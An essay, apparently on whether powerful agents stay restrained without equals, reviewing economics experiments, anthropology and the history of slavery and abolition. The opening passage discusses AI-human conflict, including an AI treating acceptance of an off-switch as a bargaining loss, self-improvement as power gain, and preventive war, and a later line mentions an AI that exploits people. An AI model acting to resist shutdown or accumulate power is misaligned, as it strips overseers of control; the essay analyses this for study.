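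Political scientists call this a preventive war. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and Germany's entry into war in 1914, which some argue was meant to stop Russia from becoming stronger. He cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational opponents may be able to adjust their agreements to a gradual shift in power, but that a sudden shift is much more dangerous. AI capabilities might increase suddenly, especially if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

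Some of the terms humans would most want from an AI would shift the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI in every later negotiation, while being allowed to improve itself a little would make it a little stronger the next time the two sides bargained. Goldstein thinks this makes compromise over such terms unusually hard.

Reciprocity might not help much either. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can use tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Goldstein points out that this requires each side to have something that corresponds to what the other has. Two countries can spare each other's cities, but if an AI has no cities or civilians, humans cannot offer to spare them in return. Its data centres might even be inside human cities, so people could not attack the AI without killing their own citizens.

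Goldstein suggests deliberately creating some of the missing equivalents. He mentions a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard for published "price lists", which here might match each human city with a group of computers. AI systems could also have their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also recommends more trade, which legal rights might encourage, better tests of military capability, and a limit on how fast AI systems can improve. Such a limit would most directly address the fear of what happens next year, but humans would have to check that AI systems were keeping to it, and they currently lack the reliable measurements to do so.

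## How people behave when they cannot be caught

Glaucon predicted that a just man with a ring of invisibility would steal like anyone else. Economists have run weaker versions of his test, in which they remove punishment, future dealings or the chance of detection but leave everyone as powerful as before. If people then stop behaving well, fear of how others would respond was probably restraining them. People who still behave well may have internalised restraint, although they may also be acting out of habit, confusion or a suspicion that someone is watching.

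### Contributions with and without punishment

The usual test is the public goods game. Each of four players receives 20 tokens, worth real money, and privately decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project earns 0.4 tokens for each of the four, including those who put nothing in. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32. But a player who keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute everything gets 44, and the others get 24 each. Whatever the others do, a player earns the most by contributing nothing, so four selfish players end up with 20 each.

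Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play ten rounds of this game without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could then assign points to them. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 per cent. Punishing cost the punisher between 1 token for a single point and 30 tokens for ten. Some groups stayed together throughout, while others changed members at random after every round. Nobody learned who the other players were.

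| Groups | Punishment possible? | Average contribution, all rounds | Average contribution, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing | No | 3.7 of 20 | 1.9 of 20 |
| Changing | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5 per cent of players contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, and 53 per cent of the same players contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped in the first round that allowed punishment, before anyone had used it. They dropped in the first round after it ended, so ten rounds of generous contributions had not created a habit strong enough to last without the threat of punishment.

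The threat of punishment was serious. In the fixed groups, players who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points. At that rate, a player who kept everything while the others gave everything would lose about 68 per cent of his 44 tokens and leave with 14, less than half of what he would have had by contributing.

A purely selfish player would never have carried out this threat, however, because punishing cost money and, in the changing groups, the punisher was very unlikely to meet the offender again. *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) reports a later experiment in which cooperation again flourished with punishment and broke down without it, although punishers gained nothing by punishing. The paper traces the punishment to negative emotions towards free-riders. This supports Byrnes's claim that peers restrain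 one another largely because they themselves care about norms.

People also cooperate more in the early rounds than in the last ones. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 experiments without punishment, in which average contributions in the early rounds were between 40 and 60 per cent. By the final round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing. Many people seem willing to contribute as long as others do, but when they cannot punish a free-rider, they can respond only by contributing less themselves.

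The fall in contributions therefore exaggerates how many people were contributing only out of fear. Suppose that in a group of ten, two people always contribute, one contributes only under threat, and seven contribute as long as everyone else does. With punishment, all ten contribute. Without it, the one who needed the threat stops and the seven soon follow, so contributions fall by 80 per cent even though the threat was directly restraining only one person in ten.

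### When people punish the generous

People who can punish each other sometimes punish cooperators as well as free-riders. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran public goods experiments with comparable groups of participants in 16 places around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much. This antisocial punishment is odd because a high contributor makes money for everyone else in the group, including the people who pay to punish him.

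*Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* lists students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens among those who often punished generous players, in contrast to students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich. In *Human nature the world over not so fast*, the science journalist Begley reports that average contributions ranged from 29 per cent of the tokens in the least cooperative group to 90 per cent in the most cooperative. She describes antisocial punishment as revenge on people who enforce cooperation. That is plausible, but a player might equally resent a generous player for making him look stingy.

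In some places, antisocial punishment cancelled the gain in cooperation that punishment usually brings. Herrmann and colleagues found more of it in countries where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak. The economist Herbert Gintis linked it to a lack of democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China scores badly on measures of democracy yet had relatively little antisocial punishment.

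These results count against the view that only equals impose restraint. The players in every city had the same power to punish each other, but that power brought cooperation in only some cities. Equals who do not already share a norm of cooperation may use their power to punish people for cooperating.

### Cooperation and the chance of meeting again

People can also punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate with him later, as they do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. To test this, experimenters have two people play the game repeatedly, and after each round a computer randomly determines whether there will be another. The chance of another round serves as the discount factor, because players care less about future rounds when they are less likely to happen.

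In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and more than 157,000 choices. They estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with one set of payoffs.

| Chance of another round | Cooperation in a player's 1st game | Cooperation in a player's 15th game |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 49% | 20% |
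| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| About 90% | 62% | 81% |

With these payoffs, the threat of losing future cooperation can deter a selfish player only if the chance of another round is at least one in three. Beginners largely ignored this, and about half of them cooperated even when the game would probably end after one round. Perhaps they were following their everyday manners or had not yet understood the game. After fourteen games, most people had stopped cooperating where it did not benefit them, and cooperation had become more common where it did.

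Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* tested whether people cooperate more in longer games simply because the games are longer, or because they fear losing future cooperation. It compared games that ended at random with games that had the same expected length but a fixed, known number of rounds. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that people cooperated significantly more when they did not know which round would be the last.

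But the prospect of future dealings was often not enough to make players cooperate. Across the pooled experiments, 53 per cent of players cooperated at the start of their fifteenth game when that prospect could in theory sustain cooperation, compared with 17 per cent when it could not. Players who cooperate with a cheat lose money, so they need some confidence in the other player as well as a reason to protect the relationship. Cooperation became common only when it was worth trying even for players who seriously doubted their partners.

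### Giving money away in secret

In both of these games, a generous player can gain if others respond well, but in the dictator game this is impossible. One person receives some money, usually $10, and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A selfish person would give nothing, but in an early experiment about a fifth of people gave $4 or more.

Those people were anonymous to the stranger but not to the experimenter, who could see what each of them had given. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, designed a version in which nobody could know what anyone else had given. Twelve of the fourteen unmarked envelopes in each session contained ten $1 notes and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two contained twenty blank slips. Each person took an envelope to the back of the room, opened it inside a large cardboard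 box, pocketed ten of the pieces of paper and sealed the rest in the envelope, so all the returned envelopes felt equally thick. A stranger who received only blank slips could not tell whether someone had kept the money or the envelope had never held any.

Of the 36 people who had money to divide, two-thirds gave nothing, and 84 per cent gave $1 or less. Four people (11 per cent) gave $3 or more, including one who gave $9. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that most apparent fairness in these games is concern about what others will think. They regarded the 11 per cent as close to the true share of people who value fairness for its own sake.

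Another of their experiments weakens the conclusion. People earned the right to decide by winning a general knowledge quiz, and the game was described as a sale instead of a division of money. Only 4 per cent gave $4 and nobody gave $5, although the experimenter could still see every choice. The researchers could not clearly distinguish these results statistically from those of the secret version. People who felt entitled to the money gave little of it away even when they could be found out.

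*Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) started from the observation that people still shared money in about 40 per cent of cases under complete anonymity. When participants had to earn the money first and made their choices in secret, nearly all of them kept all of it. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) cautions that the participants in the envelope experiment were all undergraduates at one university and may have picked up similar attitudes there.

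Dictator games measure generosity, so low giving is weaker evidence about restraint than it may seem. A player who keeps his $10 takes nothing from the stranger, unlike a shopkeeper who keeps £5 of a customer's change. Someone might feel no duty to share a windfall, let alone his earnings, but still refuse to steal when he could do so safely.

People behave better in secret when someone has trusted them. In a trust game, one player can send money to another, who can then send some back or keep it all. Fehr and Gächter (1998) report that most people send something, and that many but not all recipients send something back. They add that people also repay kindness when researchers can see only the totals and everyone knows that nobody can observe individual choices.

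More recent evidence also suggests that conscience plays a larger part than Hoffman and colleagues gave it. *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people were more generous to anonymous strangers when they knew how their choices would affect those strangers. The researchers linked this to guilt, which people can feel when nobody else knows what they have done, and found little sign that concern about being judged was responsible.

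If people were generous mainly because they feared being watched, a picture of eyes might be enough to make them give more. Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler reported in 2005 that people gave more in a dictator game when stylised eyes appeared on the computer screen. A year later, Melissa Bateson and colleagues found that people in a university coffee room paid nearly three times as much into an honesty box when the notice above it showed eyes instead of flowers. These findings became famous but have not replicated well. Stephanie Northover and colleagues pooled more than twenty experiments in 2017 and found that eyes made people neither more likely to give nor more generous on average. A 2019 review did find less antisocial behaviour, such as littering, near pictures of eyes, so the effect may be real for some kinds of conduct. People who ignore a picture may also still care about a real observer.

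### The lost wallets

The best-known evidence that people stay honest when tempted comes from *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019). Research assistants took 17,303 wallets to banks, theatres, post offices, hotels and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. The assistant told an employee at the counter that he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to deal with it, and left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent case holding a key, a shopping list and three business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held $13.45 in local currency, adjusted for local prices. The researchers waited 100 days to see whether anyone wrote to the owner.

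Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. Reporting rates rose with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and the fall in the other two was not statistically significant. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets containing $94.15. Employees there reported 46 per cent of the wallets with no money, 61 per cent of those with the smaller sum and 72 per cent of those with the larger one.

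Neither the public nor economists predicted this result. The researchers offered 299 members of the public a bonus for accurately predicting the American results. On average, these respondents expected people to report 73 per cent of the empty wallets but only 55 per cent of those with $94.15. A group of 279 leading academic economists came closer but still expected the largest sum to reduce reporting slightly.

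Cohn and colleagues considered whether employees were more afraid of punishment when more money was missing. Onlookers, security cameras and differences in American state laws on lost property did not explain why employees were more likely to report a wallet with money in it. People also did not seem to expect a larger reward for returning more money, and the wallets the researchers collected still contained over 98 per cent of the cash.

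Concern for the owner and reluctance to feel like a thief fit the results better. Employees reported wallets with a key about nine percentage points more often than otherwise identical wallets without one. A key is useful to its owner and worthless to a thief, so some employees must have cared about the owner's loss. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Adding a key did not reliably change this feeling.

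The wallet results suggest that *n*, the money value of a bad conscience in the shopkeeper's calculation, is not fixed. More people were honest when the wallet held the larger amount, even though the gain from theft was about $81 higher. If their fear of detection did not change much, the discomfort of stealing must have grown by more than $81 for some of them. So people who resist a small temptation may also resist a larger one, at least up to $94. Nobody knows where this stops, since the researchers did not test larger amounts.

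Unlike the man with the ring, the employees could in principle have been caught, because a stranger had watched each of them accept the wallet and could have come back to ask about it. Cohn and colleagues showed only that cameras and onlookers did not explain the difference in return rates between wallets with and without money. Fear of trouble at work might still explain part of the general level of honesty. Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost wallet found honesty* adds that the stranger appeared to have chosen not to keep the money himself, which may have encouraged the employee to be honest too.

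The measure can also miss honest behaviour, because an employee who put the wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner to come in would count as having failed to return it. Reporting rates ranged from 14 to 76 per cent across countries, and some of that variation may reflect differences in how people use email.

### Following a pointless rule

Returning a wallet involves both respect for a norm and concern for the owner. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 people that separated the two. Participants moved a circle across a screen and could earn more by breaking an arbitrary rule. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one, but between 55 and 70 per cent followed it anyway.

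Many people who follow rules when they cannot be caught may still be thinking of other people. According to The Boar's *One in four people will always follow rules* (2025), only about a quarter of people follow rules regardless of the consequences. In the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Lucas Molleman says people follow rules when unwatched partly because they sincerely believe the rules are legitimate and partly because they want to live up to what others seem to expect.

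*Group identity and peer effects in rule-following* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which 7,033 people had a rule for which branch of a Y-shaped maze to take. Most obeyed, but those who saw others break the rule were more likely to break it themselves, whether or not the offenders belonged to their own group. Peers therefore influence restraint by example as well as by their power to punish. Someone who no longer had to fear his equals might still behave well because he saw them behaving well, but someone with no equals would lose that influence too.

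### How far the experiments reach

These results differ too much to be combined into a single estimate of the share of human restraint that comes from enforcement. In the public goods game with changing groups, last-round contributions without punishment were about 15 per cent of what they were with it, yet more than half of people followed a pointless rule with no enforcement at all. An experiment can measure how much one kind of behaviour changes when one kind of sanction is removed, at a given price, but it cannot divide a person's restraint into fear and conscience. Many people's willingness to cooperate depends on whether others are cooperating, which depends in turn on whether someone is deterring free-riders.

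Experimenters also cannot remove all the influence that peers have already had on participants. Every participant had spent a lifetime among people who could punish them, and would return to those people after an hour or so. The experiments are therefore much better evidence about what keeps people restrained for a short time than about what made them restrained in the first place.

Sceptics also object that how people behave with a few dollars at stake and a short spell of anonymity is weak evidence of how they would behave with large and lasting impunity. A man who leaves $5 in an envelope gives up very little to keep a clear conscience. He also has little reason to work out how to exploit a situation that will soon be over. He may just do what serves him well in ordinary life, where people do find out.

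Habits carried into the laboratory are some evidence of internalisation, because people keep to them when nobody can respond. But a person can have a habit without caring about the norm or the victim, and may drop it when he notices that it costs him money. In the repeated games where players had little future together, cooperation fell from 49 to 20 per cent within fifteen games. Some of those players had probably lost patience with partners who cheated them, but the fall still suggests that many habits would not survive years of impunity. The wallet results are harder to explain by habit alone, since few people handle lost wallets often, and people were more honest when honesty cost them more money.

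Until 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking fines because their immunity meant they did not have to pay. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), the economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel counted more than 150,000 unpaid tickets between November 1997 and the end of 2002. Diplomats from some countries ran up over a hundred each in a year, while those from Norway and Sweden, who had the same immunity, left none unpaid. In late 2002 the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, and violations fell by about 98 per cent. The threat of losing their plates evidently restrained the worst offenders, but the Norwegian and Swedish diplomats had shown restraint without it.

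## How people behave when they have no equals

The man with Glaucon's ring is safe because nobody can see him, whereas a planter who flogged a slave in front of the whole estate was safe because nobody who objected could do anything about it. Experiments on secrecy are little help with the second case, where the victim knows who did the harm. Anthropologists, economists and historians have better evidence, although all of it concerns people whose power was incomplete.

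### Bands that dominate their leaders

Chimpanzees and gorillas live under dominant males, and people have often lived under kings. But in many small communities of hunters, herders or gardeners, the adult men live roughly as political equals. Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, argued that people in these communities keep themselves equal on purpose, by joining forces to dominate any man who tries to dominate them. Earlier anthropologists had attributed the equality to circumstances, such as the difficulty of getting rich when you have to carry everything you own to the next camp.

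When people try to stop a member of their group from dominating the rest, they usually begin gently. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, a hunter who has killed a large animal can expect to be told that it is a bag of bones and hardly worth carrying home. One man told the anthropologist Richard Lee that people say such things to stop a successful young hunter from thinking of himself as a chief. People can also ignore a bossy man's orders or move away from him.

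If none of this works, they may kill him. Boehm collected reports of Australian Aborigines in parts of Arnhem Land killing aggressive men who tried to dominate them, of !Kung communities executing extremely aggressive men, and of a Yaruro chief in South America who was killed for making his own deals with outsiders. Such men had no bodyguards or police to protect them. A group that feared revenge from the man's relatives could leave the killing to his own clan.

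These reports fit Hobbes's claim that the weak can always kill the strong by joining together. They also suggest that the wish to dominate is common, since communities on several continents had ways of restraining it. They cannot show how many men would have become tyrants without these restraints, because the men Boehm describes all lived under them. The equality was mostly between people who could enforce it. In some of these societies, a coalition of older men had authority over women and younger men.

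### Whether executions made people milder

In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, the primatologist Wrangham (2021) thinks that killings like these changed human nature. Once our ancestors could talk well enough to plot, several weak men could agree in advance to kill a strong one at little risk to themselves. Men who flew into rages then died younger and left fewer children. Thieves, troublemakers and the persistently selfish faced the same threat, so having a conscience and conforming became safer. Wrangham estimates that this has gone on for at least 12,000 generations.

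Wrangham calls the result self-domestication, because human bones changed in some of the same ways as the bones of domesticated animals. Over about 300,000 years, human faces became shorter, teeth smaller, and men and women more alike in build. To compare people with chimpanzees, Wrangham also examined 13 severe attacks by groups of chimpanzees on males of their own community. The top male was an attacker in six of them and a victim in three. Chimpanzee gangs therefore tended to help the bully, which might explain why chimpanzees still have bullies in charge.

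Wrangham admits that nobody knows how often early humans executed each other, and that theorists have not worked out exactly when killing a dominant male would benefit his subordinates. The bones could have changed for other reasons. An earlier review, *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019), discussed nine explanations, including women choosing gentler mates.

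If he is right, people first became restrained because they had near-equals, but the restraint is now partly inborn and might survive without them. It would do much less to prevent planned violence, though, because executions would have weeded out hot temper much more than cold planning, which the executioners themselves needed. It would also do much less to protect outsiders, because people would have evolved to be kind to members of their own group, who might otherwise have killed them.

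### Whether early societies were equal at all

Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, dispute Boehm and Wrangham's assumption that our ancestors lived much as the !Kung did in the twentieth century. Farmers had taken much of the richest land, especially along rivers and coasts, so the foragers anthropologists met were not a fair sample of earlier ones. Neighbouring peoples had also changed how these foragers lived. Before herders and their headmen took control of !Kung land in the 1920s, !Kung leaders seem to have inherited their positions, and visitors were supposed to ask their permission before drinking from a waterhole.

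Foragers often settled down and accepted rulers where food was plentiful and reliable. The Calusa of Florida, for example, lived mainly on fish and shellfish, and in the 1500s a hereditary king ruled 50 to 60 of their villages, collected tribute and supported full-time soldiers. Some foragers on the Pacific coast of North America kept slaves. Singh and Glowacki list settled foragers in 34 regions and report marked inequality in half of them. Boehm left settled foragers out of the database he used to reconstruct early human life.

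The list is less informative about the period that matters most to Wrangham. Of the 17 cases with marked inequality, only two reach back into the last ice age, both near its end. Singh and Glowacki base their case for earlier inequality on signs that people were already living on rich coastal food, which has often gone with hierarchy in recent centuries. In *Farewell to the Childhood of Man*, Wengrow and Graeber suggest that many ice-age foragers alternated between equality and hierarchy with the seasons.

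This criticism weakens the claim that hundreds of thousands of years of equality tamed us, but it does not much weaken the argument from equals. Singh and Glowacki discuss one explanation in which a group holding the best fishing ground can exploit everyone else up to the point where leaving or fighting would be better for those being exploited. Thompson's AI skims for the same reason. On this account, foragers had no special dislike of ruling others, and they did it wherever the others had nowhere good to go.

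### Games with a strong player

*Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (2010), by Nikos Nikiforakis, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace, describes a public goods experiment that made players unequal by giving some of them harsher fines to impose. The strong players contributed about as much as the weak ones, but they punished more and earned more. Groups of unequal players cooperated about as well as groups of equals with the same average power. But players didn't know who had punished them, so the weak couldn't retaliate against a particular person.

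In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (2015), Bone, Wallace and colleagues had 120 people play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 50 rounds. If both players cooperated, each earned 1 point. If one cheated a cooperator, the cheater earned 3 points and the cooperator lost 2. After each round, either player could give up 1 point to punish the other. A weak player's punishment took 1 point from the other player, and a strong player's took 4. Players could also sit out any round.

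| Player | Partner | Cost of being punished | Rounds in which the player cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 1 point | 70% |
| Strong | Weak | 1 point | 78% |
| Weak | Strong | 4 points | 77% |
| Strong | Strong | 4 points | 84% |

Cheating a cooperator brought 2 extra points. A strong partner's punishment took away more than that and a weak partner's took away less, so a strong player could have come out ahead in that round by cheating a weak one, even if the weak player always punished. Strong players cooperated less when their partner was weak, but only by six percentage points.

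Much of this is probably because weak partners had other ways to respond. They could stop cooperating in the next round or refuse to play, and they sat out 19 per cent of rounds against strong partners, compared with 12 per cent against other weak players. Bone and colleagues found that cheats were most likely to start cooperating again when their partner had cooperated, and that punishing them as well gave no further benefit. So one side in the game could punish harder, but both still needed each other. That is closer to the present relationship between people and AI systems than to the one pessimists fear.

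Power did make players more willing to punish. Strong players who had cooperated punished a cheating partner 59 per cent of the time if the partner was weak and 39 per cent if the partner was strong. Even strong players who had themselves cheated punished weak partners for cheating about a quarter of the time.

A bargaining experiment comes closer to showing how people treat someone who is helpless. In the usual game, one player proposes how to share some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Michel Handgraaf and colleagues, in *Less Power or Powerless?* (2008), varied how much of the money a rejection destroyed. Proposers offered less as recipients became less able to do damage, but offered more again when recipients could do none at all. At that point, proposers seem to have stopped seeing the game as a contest and begun to feel responsible for the other person. Recipients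 did not expect this, and preferred having a little power to having none.

This result is consistent with Hume's view that people would treat creatures too weak to resist them with humanity. If it holds outside the laboratory, the people in most danger are those who are weak but still worth fighting, and becoming completely harmless might make them safer. But the sums were small, and it is easy to feel responsible for a stranger when only a few pounds are at stake.

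Larger temptations may overwhelm the feeling. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), put people in charge of followers who had no say in how the leader divided the money. A leader could earn more by choosing an option that reduced the group's total. In one study of 478 people, leaders did this more often when they had more followers, and also when they had more options to choose from. In a second study of 240 people, those who scored as more honest behaved better at first, but they too became more corrupt as they used their power. Leaders were chosen at random, so the difference in behaviour came from the position and not from the kind of person who seeks it. Leaders with more followers might still have behaved worse simply because they had more to take.

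### Findings about power that did not hold up

Some of the best-known research on power is much less reliable than this. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to recall having power over someone and others to recall being powerless, then asked them all to draw the letter E on their own foreheads. Those who recalled having power were nearly three times as likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing things from another's point of view. Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated a related experiment from the same paper at 20 universities in Many Labs 3 (2016) and found no such effect.

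In 2010, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported from a study of 42 people that standing in a dominant posture for two minutes changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. In 2015, Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested 200 people and found that the posture made them feel more powerful but did not change their hormones or their choices. Carney later said she no longer believed the effect was real.

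The guards' cruelty in the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, the standard story of power corrupting ordinary people, was partly obedience. Philip Zimbardo assigned students at random to be guards or prisoners, and stopped the experiment after six days because some guards had become cruel. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier showed from the archives that the experimenters had told the guards what kind of regime they wanted. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam set up a similar prison for the BBC without such instructions, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

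These failures make it unsafe to claim that psychologists have proved that a little power turns decent people bad. They don't show that power is harmless, because remembering a moment of authority, or standing with your hands on your hips, is very little like being able to ruin someone.

### Kings, and the people who become them

Absolute monarchs don't provide a better test, because they had plenty to fear. The criminologist Manuel Eisner, whose work the University of Cambridge described in 2011, studied the deaths of 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. About 22 per cent died violently, including 15 per cent who were murdered. The murder rate was roughly 1 per cent for each year on the throne, so a king who would otherwise have reigned for 20 years had nearly a one-in-five chance of being murdered in that time.

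People who murdered kings were seldom punishing them for mistreating their subjects. Enrique of Trastámara killed his half-brother, Pedro I of Castile, in 1369 and kept the throne for himself. A threat like that gives a king reason to be careful with his brothers and barons, but no reason to be gentle with a peasant. People who hope for better conduct from a ruler with secure power point out that the threat might even make him crueller to anyone he suspects. So a king's conduct, whether good or wicked, does not show how people behave without equals.

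Rulers may also have been unusual people before they ruled. Suppose one person in twenty is ruthless, and ruthless people are ten times as likely as others to reach the top. About a third of those at the top will then be ruthless, even if power changes nobody. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland found a similar effect on a small scale in 2007, when they ran one advertisement for volunteers for "a psychological study of prison life" and another that left out the prison. People who answered the first, which mentioned prison as Zimbardo's had, scored higher on aggression and the wish to dominate, and lower on empathy, than people who answered the second.

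Whether public office attracts honest or dishonest people depends on what its holders can get away with. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) had Indian students roll a die in private and paid them according to the numbers they reported. Students who seemed to be cheating were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues ran a similar test in Denmark, where corruption is much lower, and found that honest students were more likely to want government jobs.

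One explanation for the crimes of the powerful is selection, meaning that people prone to abusing power are more likely to gain it. This explains dictators quite well, but it is much less convincing for slaveholders, because thousands of ordinary people held the same kind of power. Selection would be a comforting explanation, since it would mean the rest of us could be trusted with power.

### Victims who could not hit back

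When Britain paid slaveholders compensation in the 1830s, it received about 46,000 claims, many of them from people with only a few slaves, including widows and clergymen. One earlier slaveholder, Thomas Thistlewood, was a farmer's son from Lincolnshire who went to Jamaica in 1750 and kept a diary there for over thirty years. He grew flowers, lent his neighbours books and served as a magistrate. The historian Trevor Burnard counted 3,852 sexual acts in the diary with 138 women, nearly all of them enslaved. He also flogged people constantly and invented methods of torture. His white neighbours, who could have sued or shot him, seem to have found him acceptable.

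The Atlantic slave trade is the best evidence for the argument from equals. Traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships, and nearly 2 million died on the way. The slaveholders had grown up with laws, churches and consciences, and most of them kept the rules with each other. But they had a great deal to gain from slavery, and they found reasons to think that the rules did not cover the people they enslaved.

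Conquest gives similar evidence, and the Spanish conquest of America shows unusually clearly what happened when somebody objected. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas spent decades telling the Spanish court what colonists were doing to the native peoples. In 1542 the emperor Charles V issued the New Laws, which would have ended the colonists' right to pass on native labourers to their heirs. Las Casas had nothing to fear from the people he defended, and his concern for them reached the most powerful man in Europe. But the colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who had come to enforce the laws, and Charles gave up the rule about heirs. The native labourers had no comparable power to make him keep it.

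Animals are even more helpless, since they cannot revolt, give evidence or become useful allies. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after short lives in cages or crowded sheds. Technology made this possible, and some people who worry about AI take it as a warning, because animals fared worse as humans grew more capable. Most of the people who pay for it are not cruel, and would be upset to watch it. In 2018, about 63 per cent of Californian voters chose to ban the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces. Many of them must have been buying those products, but they were willing to make everyone, including themselves, follow a rule they had not followed on their own.

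Parents have overwhelming power over a baby, who cannot retaliate, yet most babies are safe with their parents even when nobody else is in the house. One participant in an online debate about AI overlooked parents when he asked for examples of people who had such power over others, ran little risk of punishment, and did not seriously endanger them. The only people with such power he could think of were dictators, slaveholders and husbands in very patriarchal societies. Evolution gives parents a special reason to be kind, but adoptive parents and night nurses are mostly kind too. Somebody chose them for the job, and the police would come if they were cruel, but it is hard to believe that fear of the police is what keeps most people from hurting a baby.

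The effects of power over the helpless vary. Babies, patients and pets are generally treated well, while slaves, conquered peoples and farm animals have generally been treated badly. People care about the first group to begin with, and there is little money in mistreating them. Harming the second group was profitable, and the people who profited had usually learned to regard their victims as a lower kind of being. An AI system might regard humans in either way, and we cannot predict which from a difference in strength alone.

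### Why Britain turned against the slave trade

Britain's sixty-year campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the most awkward case for the argument from equals. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament still banned the trade in 1807. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, calculate that by ending it and suppressing other countries' trade, Britain lost 1.8 per cent of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867, and about 5,000 lives in total. For comparison, rich countries in the late twentieth century gave about 0.2 per cent of their national income in aid without commercial conditions.

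Most of the cost was lost business, since Britain gave up markets that its rivals then took. By 1850 Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen from 55 to 15 per cent. Kaufmann and Pape report that specialists now reject historians' earlier argument that the sugar colonies were declining anyway and that Britain had lost nothing by acting morally. The direct cost of ships, courts and diplomats was only about 0.05 per cent of national income.

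The navy achieved less than its admirers suppose. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the patrols took up more than 14 per cent of the fleet at their peak, captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Even so, other countries' ships carried some 2.1 million slaves across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. The trade collapsed only after Brazil, the largest remaining buyer, began to enforce a ban in 1850, under pressure that included a short war with Britain. But an inefficient campaign can still be sincere, and the British kept paying for this one long after they knew it was expensive.

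Defenders of the argument from equals can reasonably reply that other Britons outvoted the slaveholders, who did not restrain themselves. Planters sat in Parliament with their opponents, paid the same taxes and obeyed the same courts, and when they lost the vote they had no army to resist with. Even then, they held out for £20 million in compensation when Britain freed its own slaves, who got nothing. On this reading, abolition is another case of near-equals restraining people.

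Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain by rebelling. They had driven the French out of Haiti by 1804. In the last days of 1831, a rising that may have involved 60,000 people spread across western Jamaica. Less than two years later, Parliament passed the act to free Britain's slaves. Many of its members had concluded that the slaves would otherwise end slavery themselves.

Revolt explains much of why Britain gave up slavery in its own colonies, but not why it then spent decades chasing Portuguese and Brazilian ships, whose captives posed no threat of revolt in Jamaica. The point about near-equals does not explain why the voters cared either. In 1792 about 400,000 people signed petitions against the trade. No slave could have rewarded them for signing or punished them for not signing, and they would all pay more for sugar if they won.

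Kaufmann and Pape think the campaigners were moved mainly by a wish to purge their own country of corruption, rather than by love of foreigners. Most of the core supporters were Protestants outside the Church of England who saw the slave trade as one of the country's sins. They won partly because politicians needed their votes at several points. Sympathy therefore played a smaller part in the campaign, but this was still internalised restraint, since people can refuse to do something because it would disgrace them as well as because it would hurt the victim. Restraint based on shame may also be more reliable, because it does not require people to like the slaves.

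Britain's equals mostly opposed its searches at sea. France and the United States suspected that the searches were a trick to control their shipping. The quarrel helped to spoil Britain's alliance with France, and in 1845 France forced Britain to suspend their agreement on searches. If Britain had cared only about what other powers could do to it, it would have stopped the searches.

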